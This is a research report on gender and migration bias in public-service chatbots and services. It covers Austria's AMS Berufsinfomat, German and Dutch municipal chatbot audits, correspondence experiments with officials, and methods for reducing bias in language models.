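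The same list includes cases where the chatbot linked users' religion to their skills, suggested work with disabled people to users who had a disability, and suggested childcare to users with children. The childcare suggestions match the answer to the woman with two apprenticeships. The other cases suggest a more general fault, in which the chatbot treated any personal detail as a career interest.

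### From the question to the answer

In a second answer, dated 15 March 2024, Kocher (2024) identifies the design as retrieval-augmented generation. Together, his two answers describe these steps:

1. The user types a question into a window on the AMS website, and the system analyses it.
2. The system searches the AMS's own material, which consists of its occupational database, its encyclopaedia of occupations, its guide to training courses, and texts that staff have added by hand. Software processes about 100,000 pieces of this material every day.
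3. AI models within the system assess which pieces are relevant to the question.
4. The system sends the question and the selected pieces to a model run by OpenAI.
5. OpenAI's model writes the answer, and the user receives it with links to the sources.

Staff can follow questions and answers in real time through an editorial system and add material where an answer was poor.

In any service of this kind, bias can come from the search, the pages or the answering model. In this chatbot, it could also come from the models that assess relevance, because they can rank a page on childcare higher for a mother than for a father.

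### "No training data"

Lindner and colleagues asked which training data the AMS used and how it made sure the data contained no gender bias. Kocher replied that the AMS had used no training data in the machine learning sense, because the project did not train any models in the classical sense and only retrieved knowledge.

This is a fair description of the AMS's own work, because giving a model a page to read does not train it or leave any lasting change in it. But OpenAI had already trained the model that wrote the answers, and that model had learned its associations between gender and occupation before the AMS used it. The statement therefore does not answer the question about bias. The AMS could hardly have answered it in full, since OpenAI keeps the details of that training private.

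The second answer makes the statement harder to defend. Kocher writes that the system contains its own AI models, which do most of the assessment of the selected material. Someone must have trained these models too, whether or not it was the AMS or its contractors. He also describes gender bias as a problem of large language models that the AMS counteracts with additional content. This implies that the answering model was at least part of the cause.

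### The model or the documents

Officially, the model had little influence on the content. According to the second answer, the system does not depend directly on what OpenAI's model learned in training. But according to the first, the chatbot does draw on the model's own knowledge when a question involves general knowledge, and the developers expanded this use after pre-launch tests so that it could answer questions beyond occupations.

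Users soon found that the model readily made up missing information. *Berufsinfomat*, the second parliamentary question (Hoyos-Trauttmansdorff and Loacker, 2024), mentions that the chatbot gave salaries for professional nose-pickers, an occupation for which the AMS presumably has no page.

The man's list also includes *Fachkraft für Lagerlogistik* (warehouse logistics specialist) and *Fachverkäufer im Lebensmittelhandwerk* (food sales assistant), which are the official names of apprenticeships in Germany, not Austria. The model may have taken them from its training text, in which Germany probably appears far more often than Austria. This is only a hint, because the AMS database contains more than 17,000 job titles and may include German ones.

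Thomas Mader, who heads the careers information section at the AMS, gives the clearest account in *Mit unserem KI-Tool AMS-Berufsinfomat haben wir im AMS also eine schlagkräftige Antwort*, an interview published in June 2026. He says the AMS built the chatbot to rely mainly on its own sources but could not fully prevent the model from using its general knowledge, which does not always fit the AMS's principles. He gives stereotyped job suggestions as an example. Mader has worked with the system from the inside, so his account deserves more weight than the claim that the model's training hardly mattered. But he also has a reason to blame OpenAI's model rather than his own section's texts.

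The chatbot's source documents may also have contributed to the bias. Careers material often addresses women separately, and the chatbot is more likely to retrieve that material when a question contains the word "woman". Gendered content does not necessarily add to the bias, because some of it could make the answers less stereotyped. For example, AMS Karrierekompass, the service's careers website, published a feature in October 2024 that encourages women to enter technical occupations. The feature appeared after the chatbot's launch, and there is no evidence that the chatbot uses it. Nobody has published a count of how the chatbot's sources described women and men in January 2024.

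The search itself is another possible cause. The later repair included removing the user's gender from the question before the search, presumably because the developers thought it affected the results. In the test of German job titles, *Autor* and *Autorin* also led to different lists of occupations, although the search used the same official texts for both.

The AMS could separate these causes by saving the pages that the search selects for a woman and for a man, and then combining each set of pages with each version of the question. In this invented example, the figures show how often the answer includes a technical job:

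| | Pages found for the man | Pages found for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Man's question | 80% | 60% |
| Woman's question | 55% | 35% |

The share falls from 80 percent for the man to 35 percent for the woman, a gap of 45 percentage points. Changing only the pages lowers the share by 20 points, which is the effect of the search and the documents. Changing only the question lowers it by 25 points, which is the effect of the answering model. The minister mentions no such test in either answer.

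### Known before the launch

The AMS knew about the problem before the public did. Selected staff at its careers information centres tested the trial version, and other employees joined from 1 December 2023. That month, the AMS brought in its department for labour market policy for women, which found problems in how the chatbot handled gender and reported them to the section in charge. According to Kocher, the operating company tried hard to find solutions but had not resolved every point satisfactorily by the launch.

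The AMS's original requirements for the chatbot included gender and equality, yet the department that knows most about them joined only in the last weeks of the pilot. The minister did not say in the answers which points were still open on 3 January, or why the AMS did not wait. As far as the answers show, no law or deadline required the chatbot to start that week, so a delay would have caused little trouble.

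The developers quickly began making corrections. They made general revisions to the content on 5 January and extended the system's treatment of gender on 10 January, a day before the first parliamentary question. On 19 January they changed how the chatbot responds when users mention childcare, sexual orientation, religion or nationality.

The AMS had faced similar criticism before. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* reports that critics accused the agency's earlier scoring system for jobseekers, which was not a language model, of treating people unequally by gender and citizenship.

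### How the developers repaired it

Kocher describes the repair in detail for gender:

1. The developers searched about 140,000 questions that users had asked by 20 January for certain keywords. This produced about 5,000 questions, or 3.6 per cent, whose answers might contain a gender bias.
2. They put together a test set of about 1,000 questions and used it to develop a "gender bias indicator". This is an AI component that checks each new question and signals whether it needs special treatment.
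3. They added a function that rewrites a question in a neutral form.
4. The system now searches its sources with the rewritten question.
5. Additional instructions make the answering model aware of the problem.
6. The developers then ran regression tests, which check that a change works and has not broken anything else. They used 100 to 200 random questions from the gender test set and another 100 to 200 from all questions.

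In an invented example, a user writes, "I am a 27-year-old woman with a child and trained as a cook and a saleswoman. What else could I do?" The indicator flags the question, and the system rewrites it as "Which occupations suit a 27-year-old with training in cooking and sales?" before searching. The search would therefore return the same pages for a man with the same training.

The minister rightly answered that changing the instructions alone would not be enough. In the hiring tests with realistic prompts, models favoured women even though every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. Rewriting the question is a stronger measure because the search cannot be affected by a word that is no longer in the question. But rewriting does not remove the associations from OpenAI's model, and they can still affect the advice whenever the indicator misses a question.

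A keyword search easily finds "woman" and "mother", but it may miss quite a few users who reveal their gender in other ways, such as by writing that they are a *gelernte Köchin* (a trained cook, in the feminine form) or that their name is Anna. The indicator might have learned to recognise such cases, but only if the keyword search had already found enough of them for the test set. The minister's answers do not list the keywords.

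The early questions may also be a poor sample of what jobseekers ask. Nemeth and Steiner report that people asked the chatbot 159,000 questions in January 2024, and that the total had reached only 210,000 by May. Many of the January users were probably curious or trying to provoke a stereotyped answer. Their questions helped the developers find obvious faults, but a woman returning to work after parental leave may describe herself quite differently from these users.

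Neutral wording also has a drawback. A mother looking for training that fits around childcare needs advice that takes account of her child, and a woman asking about courses reserved for women needs advice that takes account of her gender. If the system removed these details, it would treat women and men alike but give both of these users worse advice. The tests on random questions from the whole collection, which the answer calls "false-positive tests", presumably checked that the indicator did not intervene where it should not.

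The answers describe no comparable procedure for migration. They report an improved response to users who state a nationality, but give no number of affected questions and mention no test set. About 12 per cent of the questions up to the end of January were in languages other than German, mostly English, followed by Hungarian and Dutch. A question in Hungarian suggests a migration background whatever its content, and the system cannot hide the language from a model that has to answer in it. German keywords would also do little to find gender bias in questions in other languages.

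### No figures on whether it worked

Kocher states that the AMS had reduced the biases, but the two answers contain no error rates from before or after the repair. They also leave out how many of the 5,000 questions received a biased answer, how often the indicator is right, and how many regression tests failed.

Even a perfect result in these tests would not rule out failures. If 200 random questions produced no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. With 100 questions, it could be as high as about 3 per cent, or roughly 150 of the 5,000 flagged questions. The developers also drew some test questions from the set they had used to build the indicator, and a system usually does better on questions it was tuned on than on new ones.

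The terms "true-positive" and "false-positive" suggest that the tests checked whether the indicator flagged the right questions, not whether a woman and a man now get the same suggestions. Finding that out would require a matched-pair test. The AMS could run one by reversing the gender in each of the 5,000 stored questions and comparing the answers.

The AMS's measures of success do not cover bias either. Kocher lists the number of questions, the number of languages, the share of questions about occupations, the use of the model's general knowledge, and the type of device, none of which would show whether the chatbot recommends different occupations to women and men. The ministry, as the AMS's supervisor, regularly receives these figures.

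The case establishes that the chatbot gave stereotyped answers, because the AMS found the problem itself and confirmed it to parliament. It doesn't show how often this happened or whether anyone chose a different occupation as a result. The documented harm is representational. Allocative harm is possible, for example if a woman never applies for an electronics course because the chatbot did not mention it, but the AMS did not use the chatbot to place people in jobs or decide on benefits.

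### Still in use in 2026

The Berufsinfomat is still running. The OECD's *Berufsinfomat* (2025), an entry in its AI policy database, lists the chatbot as active in July 2025, with only one major update by then, a redesign and work on gender bias. The entry adds that the chatbot might develop into a job adviser. In the June 2026 interview, Mader calls the Berufsinfomat the AMS's first large AI tool in real use.

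The AMS reported that the chatbot gave 122,150 answers in 2025, or about 10,200 a month, well below the 15,000 enquiries it had expected. The AMS now promotes the chatbot as "smart AI advice" (*smarte KI-Beratung*), although the minister had told parliament that it was never meant to replace advice from a person. Careers centre staff held 42,605 advice sessions in 2025.

Staff also use the chatbot to prepare for these sessions. Mader gives the example of asking for all the training options in a field. Such a request includes no details about the client, so gender is unlikely to affect the answer. The risk is greater when jobseekers describe themselves, as the chatbot invites them to.

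To maintain quality, the AMS holds monthly meetings on content and analyses negative feedback from users, without the help of AI. These checks can uncover wrong salaries, broken links and openly offensive answers, but they are much less likely to uncover unequal advice, because users see only the answers they receive themselves.

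## Audits of municipal and employment services in use

The AMS repaired the Berufsinfomat but did not report a matched-pair test of it. Researchers have since begun testing chatbots that German and Dutch municipalities already use, but the German team has published only its study design, and the Dutch sample is too small to show how often unequal answers occur. Better measurements exist for human officials and for a public employment agency in Barcelona that let an auditor examine five years of its records.

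### Twelve German chatbots

*Evaluating Inequality in Public Service Encounters in the Age of AI* (Ma and Eckhard, 2026) describes the first large experimental audit of local government chatbots in Germany. The audit covers twelve chatbots that municipalities and job centres run on large language models. The 8,640 interactions come from invented users whose gender, migration background and command of the language vary, while the request stays the same.

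That makes 720 interactions per chatbot. If each of the three characteristics has two versions, there are eight kinds of user, and each chatbot answers each kind 90 times. Ma and Eckhard assess how informative, relevant and consistent the answers are, how complicated their language is, and what emotional tone they have. These measures can reveal differences between factually correct answers. For instance, two answers might both name the right form for housing benefit, but only one might add that the office helps people fill it in.

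Ma and Eckhard think the chatbots could reproduce the inequality in their training text, or could treat everyone almost equally because authorities and developers know about the problem and fear lawsuits, bad press and political trouble. Ma and Eckhard also interview the officials responsible for the chatbots and representatives of the companies that build them. They expect the officials to tolerate fewer errors and less bias, and the companies to care more about adaptation and gradual improvement.

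They presented the project at a political science conference in April 2026. The abstract gives no results, and no full paper has appeared since. The audit is therefore not yet evidence for or against bias in German municipal chatbots.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

Near-equal treatment is harder to demonstrate than unequal treatment. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot about housing benefit 100 times as Anna and 100 times as Elif. Anna gets a complete answer 80 times and Elif 74 times. The gap of 6 points is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the chatbot treats them alike. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about 6 points in Elif's favour to almost 18 in Anna's, so the test was too small to rule out a serious disadvantage for Elif.

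Ma and Eckhard plan to use equivalence testing, which reverses the burden of proof. The tester first decides which gap would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then has to show that the true gap lies within those limits. One common method calculates a 90 per cent range for the gap and accepts equivalence only if the whole range fits between −5 and +5. (It uses 90 per cent because it runs two tests, one for each limit, and each has a 5 per cent risk of error.)

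The table applies this method to invented results. If half the interactions in the German audit came from each group, the row with 360 answers matches the audit of one chatbot, and the rows with 4,320 match all twelve chatbots combined.

| Answers per group | Complete answers, Anna and Elif | 90% range for the gap, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% and 74% | −3.8 to 15.8 | Inconclusive |
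| 360 | 80% and 79% | −3.9 to 5.9 | Inconclusive |
| 4,320 | 80% and 79% | −0.4 to 2.4 | Equivalent |
| 4,320 | 80% and 78% | 0.6 to 3.4 | A real difference, but within the limits |

The same one-point gap passes the test for twelve chatbots together but not for one alone. This matters because a resident of Kassel uses only Kassel's chatbot. Opposite biases in two chatbots can also cancel out in the average, so near-equality across all twelve would not show that each one is unbiased.

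Setting the limit is a judgement, which the tester should make before seeing the results. A difference of 5 percentage points may be acceptable for friendliness, but if the difference is in how often answers leave out a deadline, 500 more people in every 10,000 could miss it.

### Identical answers and simpler language

Even if a chatbot worded its answers identically for every user, the result might be poor. Ma and Eckhard propose a trade-off between bias and helpfulness, in which developers who suppress every difference between users also suppress useful adaptation. Ma and Eckhard call this "algorithmic rigidity". For example, a woman who has been learning German for a year might ask, in two short sentences with mistakes, what a childcare place costs. If the chatbot sends her the same paragraph about income certificates and assessment notices that it sends to a native speaker, it treats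 them alike, but she cannot use the answer.

Varying language and background separately makes it possible to tell adaptation from stereotyping. In this invented example, the figures are the average number of words per sentence in a chatbot's answers:

| User | Writes fluent German | Writes like a learner |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18 | 10 |
| Elif | 12 | 10 |

The chatbot shortens its sentences for both learners, which is sensible. It also shortens them for Elif when her German is fluent, and only her name can explain this. A tester who compared only the fluent Anna with the learner Elif would find a difference of eight words but could not tell how much of it was unjustified.

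Simpler sentences can also contain less information. Under the framework by Harvey and colleagues, answers to the same request in different dialects should be of equal quality, which is a more suitable standard than identical wording. An organisation that already has a quality threshold can apply it to each dialect. A municipality might require an answer about childcare to name the right form, the deadline and the office. An answer with all three would pass, regardless of its length.

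The trade-off is so far only a proposal, and it is not inevitable in principle, because a chatbot could ignore names and still respond to how people write. But it may be hard to avoid in practice, because non-standard language can itself suggest a migration background. A model that detects a learner's mistakes may therefore change its advice as well as its vocabulary.

### The Dutch benchmark

In *Benchmarking Municipal AI Chatbot Performance*, Rudzitis and Weißmüller (2025) tested every municipal chatbot then in use in the Netherlands, plus ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. They wrote 26 prompts, varied details about the user and collected 326 interactions. They judged competence by accuracy, completeness and the reliability of sources, and integrity by lawfulness, transparency, equality and privacy.

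ChatGPT-4o scored 95.7 per cent overall, significantly better than every municipal system, and some of the municipal chatbots failed to meet basic standards of lawful and equal service. But the overall score is a poor measure of discrimination, because a system with full marks on six of the criteria and only 70 per cent on equality would also score 95.7 if all seven counted equally.

Rudzitis and Weißmüller report discriminatory chatbot responses to "ethnic" usernames from an exploratory qualitative analysis. Their sample can support the claim that such responses occurred, but not an estimate of how often they occur or a ranking of the chatbots by how much they discriminate.

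The 326 interactions amount to 12 or 13 per prompt across all the systems, so each system probably answered each prompt about once. A language model may answer the same prompt differently a second time, even for the same username. If 5 per cent of a chatbot's answers were discriminatory, a set of 26 would contain none about one time in four. A single discriminatory answer could come from a chatbot that gives such answers in one conversation in twenty or in one in two. Repeating each prompt 50 times under each name would give an estimate of how often each chatbot's answers are discriminatory.

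Some municipal chatbots are not language models. Rotterdam and other Dutch municipalities use Gem, an assistant that chooses from a fixed library of answers. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, Gem calculates which answer best fits the question and passes the conversation to an employee if none fits well enough. Such a system cannot write a condescending sentence that no official has approved, but it could still misunderstand a question in broken Dutch and choose the wrong answer.

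Gem is also more likely to choose answers that earlier users rated as helpful. If most of those users were fluent in Dutch, their ratings could favour answers that suit fluent readers, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Digital Government's *AI model GPT-NL to start trial with virtual assistant Gem* (2026) reports that ICTU, which runs digital projects for Dutch public bodies, has added a Dutch language model to its own AI infrastructure for trials with Gem, and that 27 municipalities are among the first testers. A test of the library version of Gem would not apply to a version that writes its own answers.

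### Emails from German and Turkish names

How much a chatbot's bias matters depends partly on the bias of the staff who would otherwise answer. Researchers have measured how officials treat people through matched-pair tests, in which they send the officials emails from fictitious citizens.

In *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, Hemker and Rink (2017) contacted all German welfare offices and randomly varied five traits of the sender. They sent 408 emails in 2014 and 2015 asking which documents people need to apply for Hartz IV, the unemployment benefit at the time, according to the English-language news site The Local. The names sounded German, Turkish or Romanian, and the emails also varied the sender's gender, profession and writing style.

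In Hemker and Rink's study, response rates did not differ significantly, but people who appeared not to be German received answers of significantly lower quality. Hemker and Rink argue that this could discourage them from applying. Examining the content of replies is even more important when testing chatbots, because they answer almost everyone within seconds and response rates are therefore uninformative.

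They also found signs of stronger discrimination in offices that local governments ran on their own than in those in the national bureaucracy. They could not randomly assign offices to either type, so other differences between the places might explain this.

In *Are Some Citizens More Equal than Others?*, Grohs, Adam and Knill (2016) found less discrimination in German local governments. They sent two kinds of request under randomly assigned names and compared the speed, quality and service orientation of the answers. They found no evidence of general ethnic discrimination, although some ethnic differences depended on the sender's gender. The two studies covered different offices and requests, so both could be right. Finding no evidence of general discrimination also does not show that any discrimination was negligible.

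The largest of these experiments tested more than 18,000 childcare centres and is reported in idw's *ifo Institut* (2026), a press release from a German science news service. In March 2021, researchers sent the centres identical emails from fictitious parents with randomly assigned German- or Turkish-sounding names. About 71 per cent of centres replied to the German-sounding names and 66 per cent to the Turkish-sounding ones.

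Parents with Turkish names were also about 20 per cent less likely to receive a concrete offer of a place, and the replies they got were shorter and less helpful. Assistants rated more than 12,000 replies without knowing the parents' names. Parents with Turkish names remained at a disadvantage when their email signature mentioned a university degree, so assumptions about education alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

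Henning Hermes, one of the researchers, suggests that busy centre managers may first answer the families they expect to create less work. In an accompanying survey of more than 400 managers, almost four in five handled such requests alone, and they received 14 a week on average. A chatbot would remove this cause, since it can handle extra conversations without effort. But it would not help if managers still decided who got a place, and about 85 per cent said they did.

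These results provide a rough human baseline. In the equivalence test above, the childcare centres' gap of 5 points would fall exactly on the limit, which suggests that a municipality should choose a stricter limit. But none of these experiments tested a chatbot and the office that uses it with the same question, so they cannot show which treats people more equally.

### The trial of 1,800 municipalities

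Köhler and Niggemeyer (2026) registered a further German experiment, *Municipal Responsiveness to Email Inquiries in Germany*, with a plan to email 1,800 municipalities once each in March 2026. Half of the emails were to be about a parking permit and half about a support aide for a schoolchild with special educational needs. The senders' names were to be Vanessa Fischer, Timo Schulz, Zümra Cetin and Hasim Aksoy. The registry entry still describes the trial as in development and contains no results.

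The design could show whether officials discriminate more when a request is complicated, because explaining school support takes much more effort than explaining a parking permit. However, each combination of gender and origin has only one name, so the researchers could not tell a reaction to Turkish names from a reaction to "Hasim Aksoy". The sample is also modest. If municipalities replied at the same rates as the childcare centres, a test with 1,800 emails would miss the 5-point gap more than a third of the time.

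### How officials talk to women and men

In *Inequality in frontline communication*, Friedrich and Eckhard (2025) studied face-to-face conversations, which emails reveal little about. They analysed 154 recorded conversations in German local public services, with about 20,000 utterances. Officials used more complex and more emotional language with men than with women. The official's own gender made no consistent difference, and it did not matter whether the official and the client were of the same gender.

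*Inequality in frontline communication*, Khodr's summary of the study of the same title, describes recordings made by 28 officials between 2021 and 2023. The officials, some of whom worked in job centres, carried recording devices for one to three months and switched them on when clients agreed. The researchers scored the complexity of the speech with rules based on guidelines for plain German, and its emotion with several dictionaries and automatic classifiers. Officials expressed both more positive and more negative emotion towards men.

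Officials' simpler speech to women could be helpful or condescending. Khodr concludes that women may receive less detailed information, but the scores measure how officials spoke, not how much they told clients or what clients received afterwards. An official who explains a form to a woman in plainer words may still give her more information than a man gets.

The study also did not use matched pairs, so women and men may have come with different problems. The controls covered the type of office but apparently not the reason for the visit. The 20,000 utterances also provide less evidence than 20,000 independent ones would, because utterances within a conversation resemble each other. The researchers treated them as independent because conversations and officials explained only 2 to 8 per cent of the variation. With about 130 utterances per conversation, however, even 2 per cent would make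 them equivalent to only about 5,600 independent utterances, and 8 per cent to about 1,800. That is still considerable evidence, and comparisons within the same official pointed in the same direction.

The recordings are useful for judging chatbots because Ma and Eckhard also measure complexity and emotional tone. If their chatbots addressed women and men equally on both measures, they would treat them more uniformly than these officials do, but it would still be unclear which treatment served people better.

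Attitude surveys are a less reliable guide to how staff treat clients. idw's *Ethnisch diskriminierende Einstellungen in Bundesbehörden* (2026) describes a survey of 12,833 staff at four German federal agencies. Overall, ethnically discriminatory attitudes were about as common among them as in the general population, but they were more common in the federal police and customs and less common in the employment agency and the migration office. The researchers found that staff partly conceal racist attitudes when asked directly. A job centre therefore cannot infer from such figures that its staff treat clients more fairly than a chatbot would.

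### What five years of decisions add

All the tests with fictitious citizens are limited because nobody actually gets or loses a job. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined what happened to real jobseekers at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022 contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

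An employer sends the agency a vacancy. An agency analyst chooses search terms and filters for the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. Galdón-Clavell divides this process into seven stages and compares how women and men, and people of different origins, move through them.

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. The difference is not statistically significant, but the shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 7 per cent below men's. The figures are probably incomplete because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist.

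The gaps are clearer in shortlisting. The last column shows women's shortlisting rate divided by men's. A ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign under a common United States benchmark, but European law sets no such threshold.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
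| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for the low-paid and part-time jobs but worse for the others. The system also matched women to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than for men. Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, so the gap was not only due to women and men working in different sectors.

Women's share in real estate and architecture fell from 27.0 per cent in the search results to 14.6 per cent in the shortlists. In healthcare, where women were already a large majority, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. If the analysts caused these shifts, a test of the search software alone would not detect them.

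The results on origin are worrying but less reliable. Candidates from Spain reached a shortlist in 10.27 per cent of cases, those from other EU countries in 5.80 per cent and those from outside the EU in 6.48 per cent. The non-EU group is small, and its size is unclear. Galdón-Clavell gives it as 242, but also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077 per cent of the group to employers. One person in 242 is 0.41 per cent, so the two figures must use different counts, perhaps people and applications. The data also lack information on language skills and recognised qualifications, which could account for part of the gap. Even with that information, country of origin would not identify the Spanish-born children of immigrants.

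Five years of records also show changes that a single test would miss. The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate roughly halved, from 18 to 9 per cent, so Galdón-Clavell leaves open whether the system became fairer. If both rates had simply halved, the gap would have fallen only to about 3.2 points, so women's chances improved relative to men's. However, the kinds of candidates and vacancies may also have changed.

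The records also include no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts may have excluded them with TalentClue's age filter, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Testing the system with invented 40-year-old applicants would not reveal this gap.

Because the audit used real cases, the causes of the differences in outcomes it found are uncertain. The records contain no data on qualifications, skills or experience, and 24 per cent of them do not state a gender. The differences may come from the candidates, TalentClue or the analysts, whose search terms the agency never recorded. Galdón-Clavell therefore does not present them as proof that any one component discriminates.

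These findings are not evidence about language models. Galdón-Clavell does not identify any component as a language model, and TalentClue does not disclose whether its search compares exact words, similar spellings or meanings. A search by meaning might use an embedding model like those in the test of German job titles. The records end two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they predate the systems that job centres are now adopting.

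### A favourable score that can cost support

Austria's earlier scoring system for jobseekers, AMAS, predicted people's chances of finding work to help AMS staff allocate support. It was not a language model either. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* evaluates it on records of young jobseekers in Vienna and finds that it would misclassify more than 30 per cent of them. It tended to wrongly place women in the high-chance group, which the AMS did not prioritise for support.

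In Barcelona, women were at a disadvantage where the system selected them less often, but in Vienna a woman could lose a training course because AMAS rated her prospects too highly. An auditor who checked only which sex received better scores would have concluded that AMAS favoured women.

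## What reduces the bias, and what authorities must check

A city will want to fix a chatbot that gives Elif less complete answers than Anna. Researchers have tried to reduce such bias by changing the training text, the trained model, or the question or answer. Changing the training text is arguably the best way to address the cause, but only a developer can do it. An authority buys a finished model and still has legal duties towards the people who use the service.

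### Rewriting the training text

To test a change in the training text, researchers have to pretrain a new model on each version, which few can afford. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) therefore uses a small model that learns from 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 13. A training run took just over 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older Google model often used in bias research. Both models learn by filling in hidden words instead of continuing a text.

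Words for men made up 2.07 per cent of the small corpus and words for women 1.03 per cent. The researchers balanced it with counterfactual data augmentation, which copies every sentence that contains a gendered word and reverses the gender in the copy. For example, "The nurse finished her shift" is copied as "The nurse finished his shift". This enlarged the corpus by about 59 per cent, so they also trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both models learned some grammar more slowly at first. The balanced text clearly reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, while the duplicates reduced it only a little, so most of the effect must come from the balance itself.

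In the nurse example from the start of this reference, if "she" follows "the nurse said that" 80 times and "he" 20 times, adding the reversed copies brings both to 100, and the best prediction becomes 50 per cent for each. The model then predicts the original text less well and no longer learns that most nurses are women. Lacking that association helps when the model drafts a job advertisement but is a drawback when someone asks about the nursing workforce.

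Origin is harder to swap in a text than gender. If a program replaces "Elif" with "Lena" in a sentence about renewing a residence permit, the result is odd or false. Trhlik and colleagues also tried a more flexible method, having a language model rewrite the corpus and randomly change references to race and gender. This reduced bias more than balancing gender alone and slightly improved the trained model's language ability. No version of the experiment covered migration.

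About 3.4 per cent of the sentences were toxic or hateful, even though much of the corpus consists of speech and books for children. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because Llama introduced its own biases. Deletion therefore worked better here, but on web text it can also remove text in dialect and pages about minorities, as happened when C4 was filtered with a word list.

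Trhlik and colleagues show most of these results as curves over training, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of their effects. It is also uncertain whether the ranking holds for a modern chatbot. Across several other debiasing methods, the changes in the small model and in BERT correlated at 0.98. However, the researchers calculated this correlation from the combination of bias and performance that agrees best, which tends to overstate the match. The small model also cannot write a care summary or advise a jobseeker, and the researchers recommend it only for finding promising methods to test on larger models.

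That second step takes a lot of computing time. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days, and a corpus 59 per cent larger would add about four weeks if training time grew in proportion.

### Changing a trained model

Developers can also continue training a finished model on balanced examples. Earlier work on three open models found that this reduced bias in the answers, but the associations inside the models could still be measured. In *A Representation-Level Assessment of Bias Mitigation in Foundation Models*, Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that these internal associations can change too. They compared BERT with a version whose training had included gender-reversed sentences, after training both to predict which candidates a recruitment system would shortlist.

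For each candidate, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal numbers for "male" or "female" were to those for the job. They then compared the two sets of similarities using a statistic that is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The statistic fell from 0.26 to 0.13 for jobs in human resources and from 0.52 to 0.16 for plumbers, where the difference was no longer significant.

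A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a weaker stereotype. In the original BERT, "plumber" was unexpectedly closer to "female" than to "male", so the method was not correcting the stereotype that plumbers are men. On 40 invented sentence pairs covering more occupations, the gaps were not significant before or after the correction. The comparison measured positions inside the model, so it does not show whether more women reached the shortlist.

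This result may differ from the earlier one because the models were changed at different stages. The altered BERT had learned from gender-reversed text, whereas the earlier researchers corrected assistants that had already been trained. But Nizhnichenkov and colleagues report a similar shift between Llama 2 and its chat version, which differ mainly in post-training, so timing cannot fully explain the difference.

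A third technique, iterative nullspace projection, edits the internal numbers themselves. It trains a simple classifier to recognise gender from them, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats until no such classifier works. In tests by Trhlik and colleagues, targeting gender lowered overall bias in all three models, but targeting race did not lower it and made the models less accurate. An authority should therefore not accept evidence about gender as proof that a method works for origin. More complex classifiers can often still recover the group after such editing.

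All these methods need access to the model's parameters. A supplier that builds on an open model such as Llama has that access, while a city that rents a commercial model over the internet does not.

### Correcting the answer

Anyone can change a model's instructions at almost no cost, but instructions are a weak safeguard. In the realistic hiring tests, models favoured women despite being told not to discriminate. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a test on policy advice. Testers asked which position the evidence supported most strongly and changed only the politician who would receive the briefing, from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat. The answer reversed, although the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based assessment. This did not happen in every test, but it shows that asking for objectivity does not guarantee it.

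A stronger approach has a second model check the text. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) compares three ways to do this on sentences with a missing word. In the first, a judge model picks the best of eight candidate words. In the second, the writing model checks its own word against a list of eight fairness principles. In the third, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the writing model revises it, up to five times. GPT-4o mini was the judge throughout. The table gives its average fairness scores in English, where 1 means completely fair.

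| Writing model | No correction | Best of eight | Self-check | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Choosing among eight candidates failed with the three small models because they kept generating nearly the same word. Critique and revision also worked in Urdu, with gains of 0.25 to 0.30.

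The scores in the last column are partly circular, because the judge that returns a word for revision until it scores 0.8 also gives the final score. Nobody asked people from the groups concerned whether the results were fairer. In one example, the model had to continue a sentence in which nurses look to a new lead surgeon. The uncorrected model wrote "him" and scored 0.30, while the revised version wrote "her" and scored 1.00. But a system that made every surgeon a woman would be as far from an even split as one that made every surgeon a man.

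The gain was smaller in free text. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 on ten prompts, and the small models often lost fluency. Revision took little computation, since the system rewrote only about 8 words in 100. Checking took more, at 1.15 calls to the judge per word, or about 230 calls for a 200-word letter.

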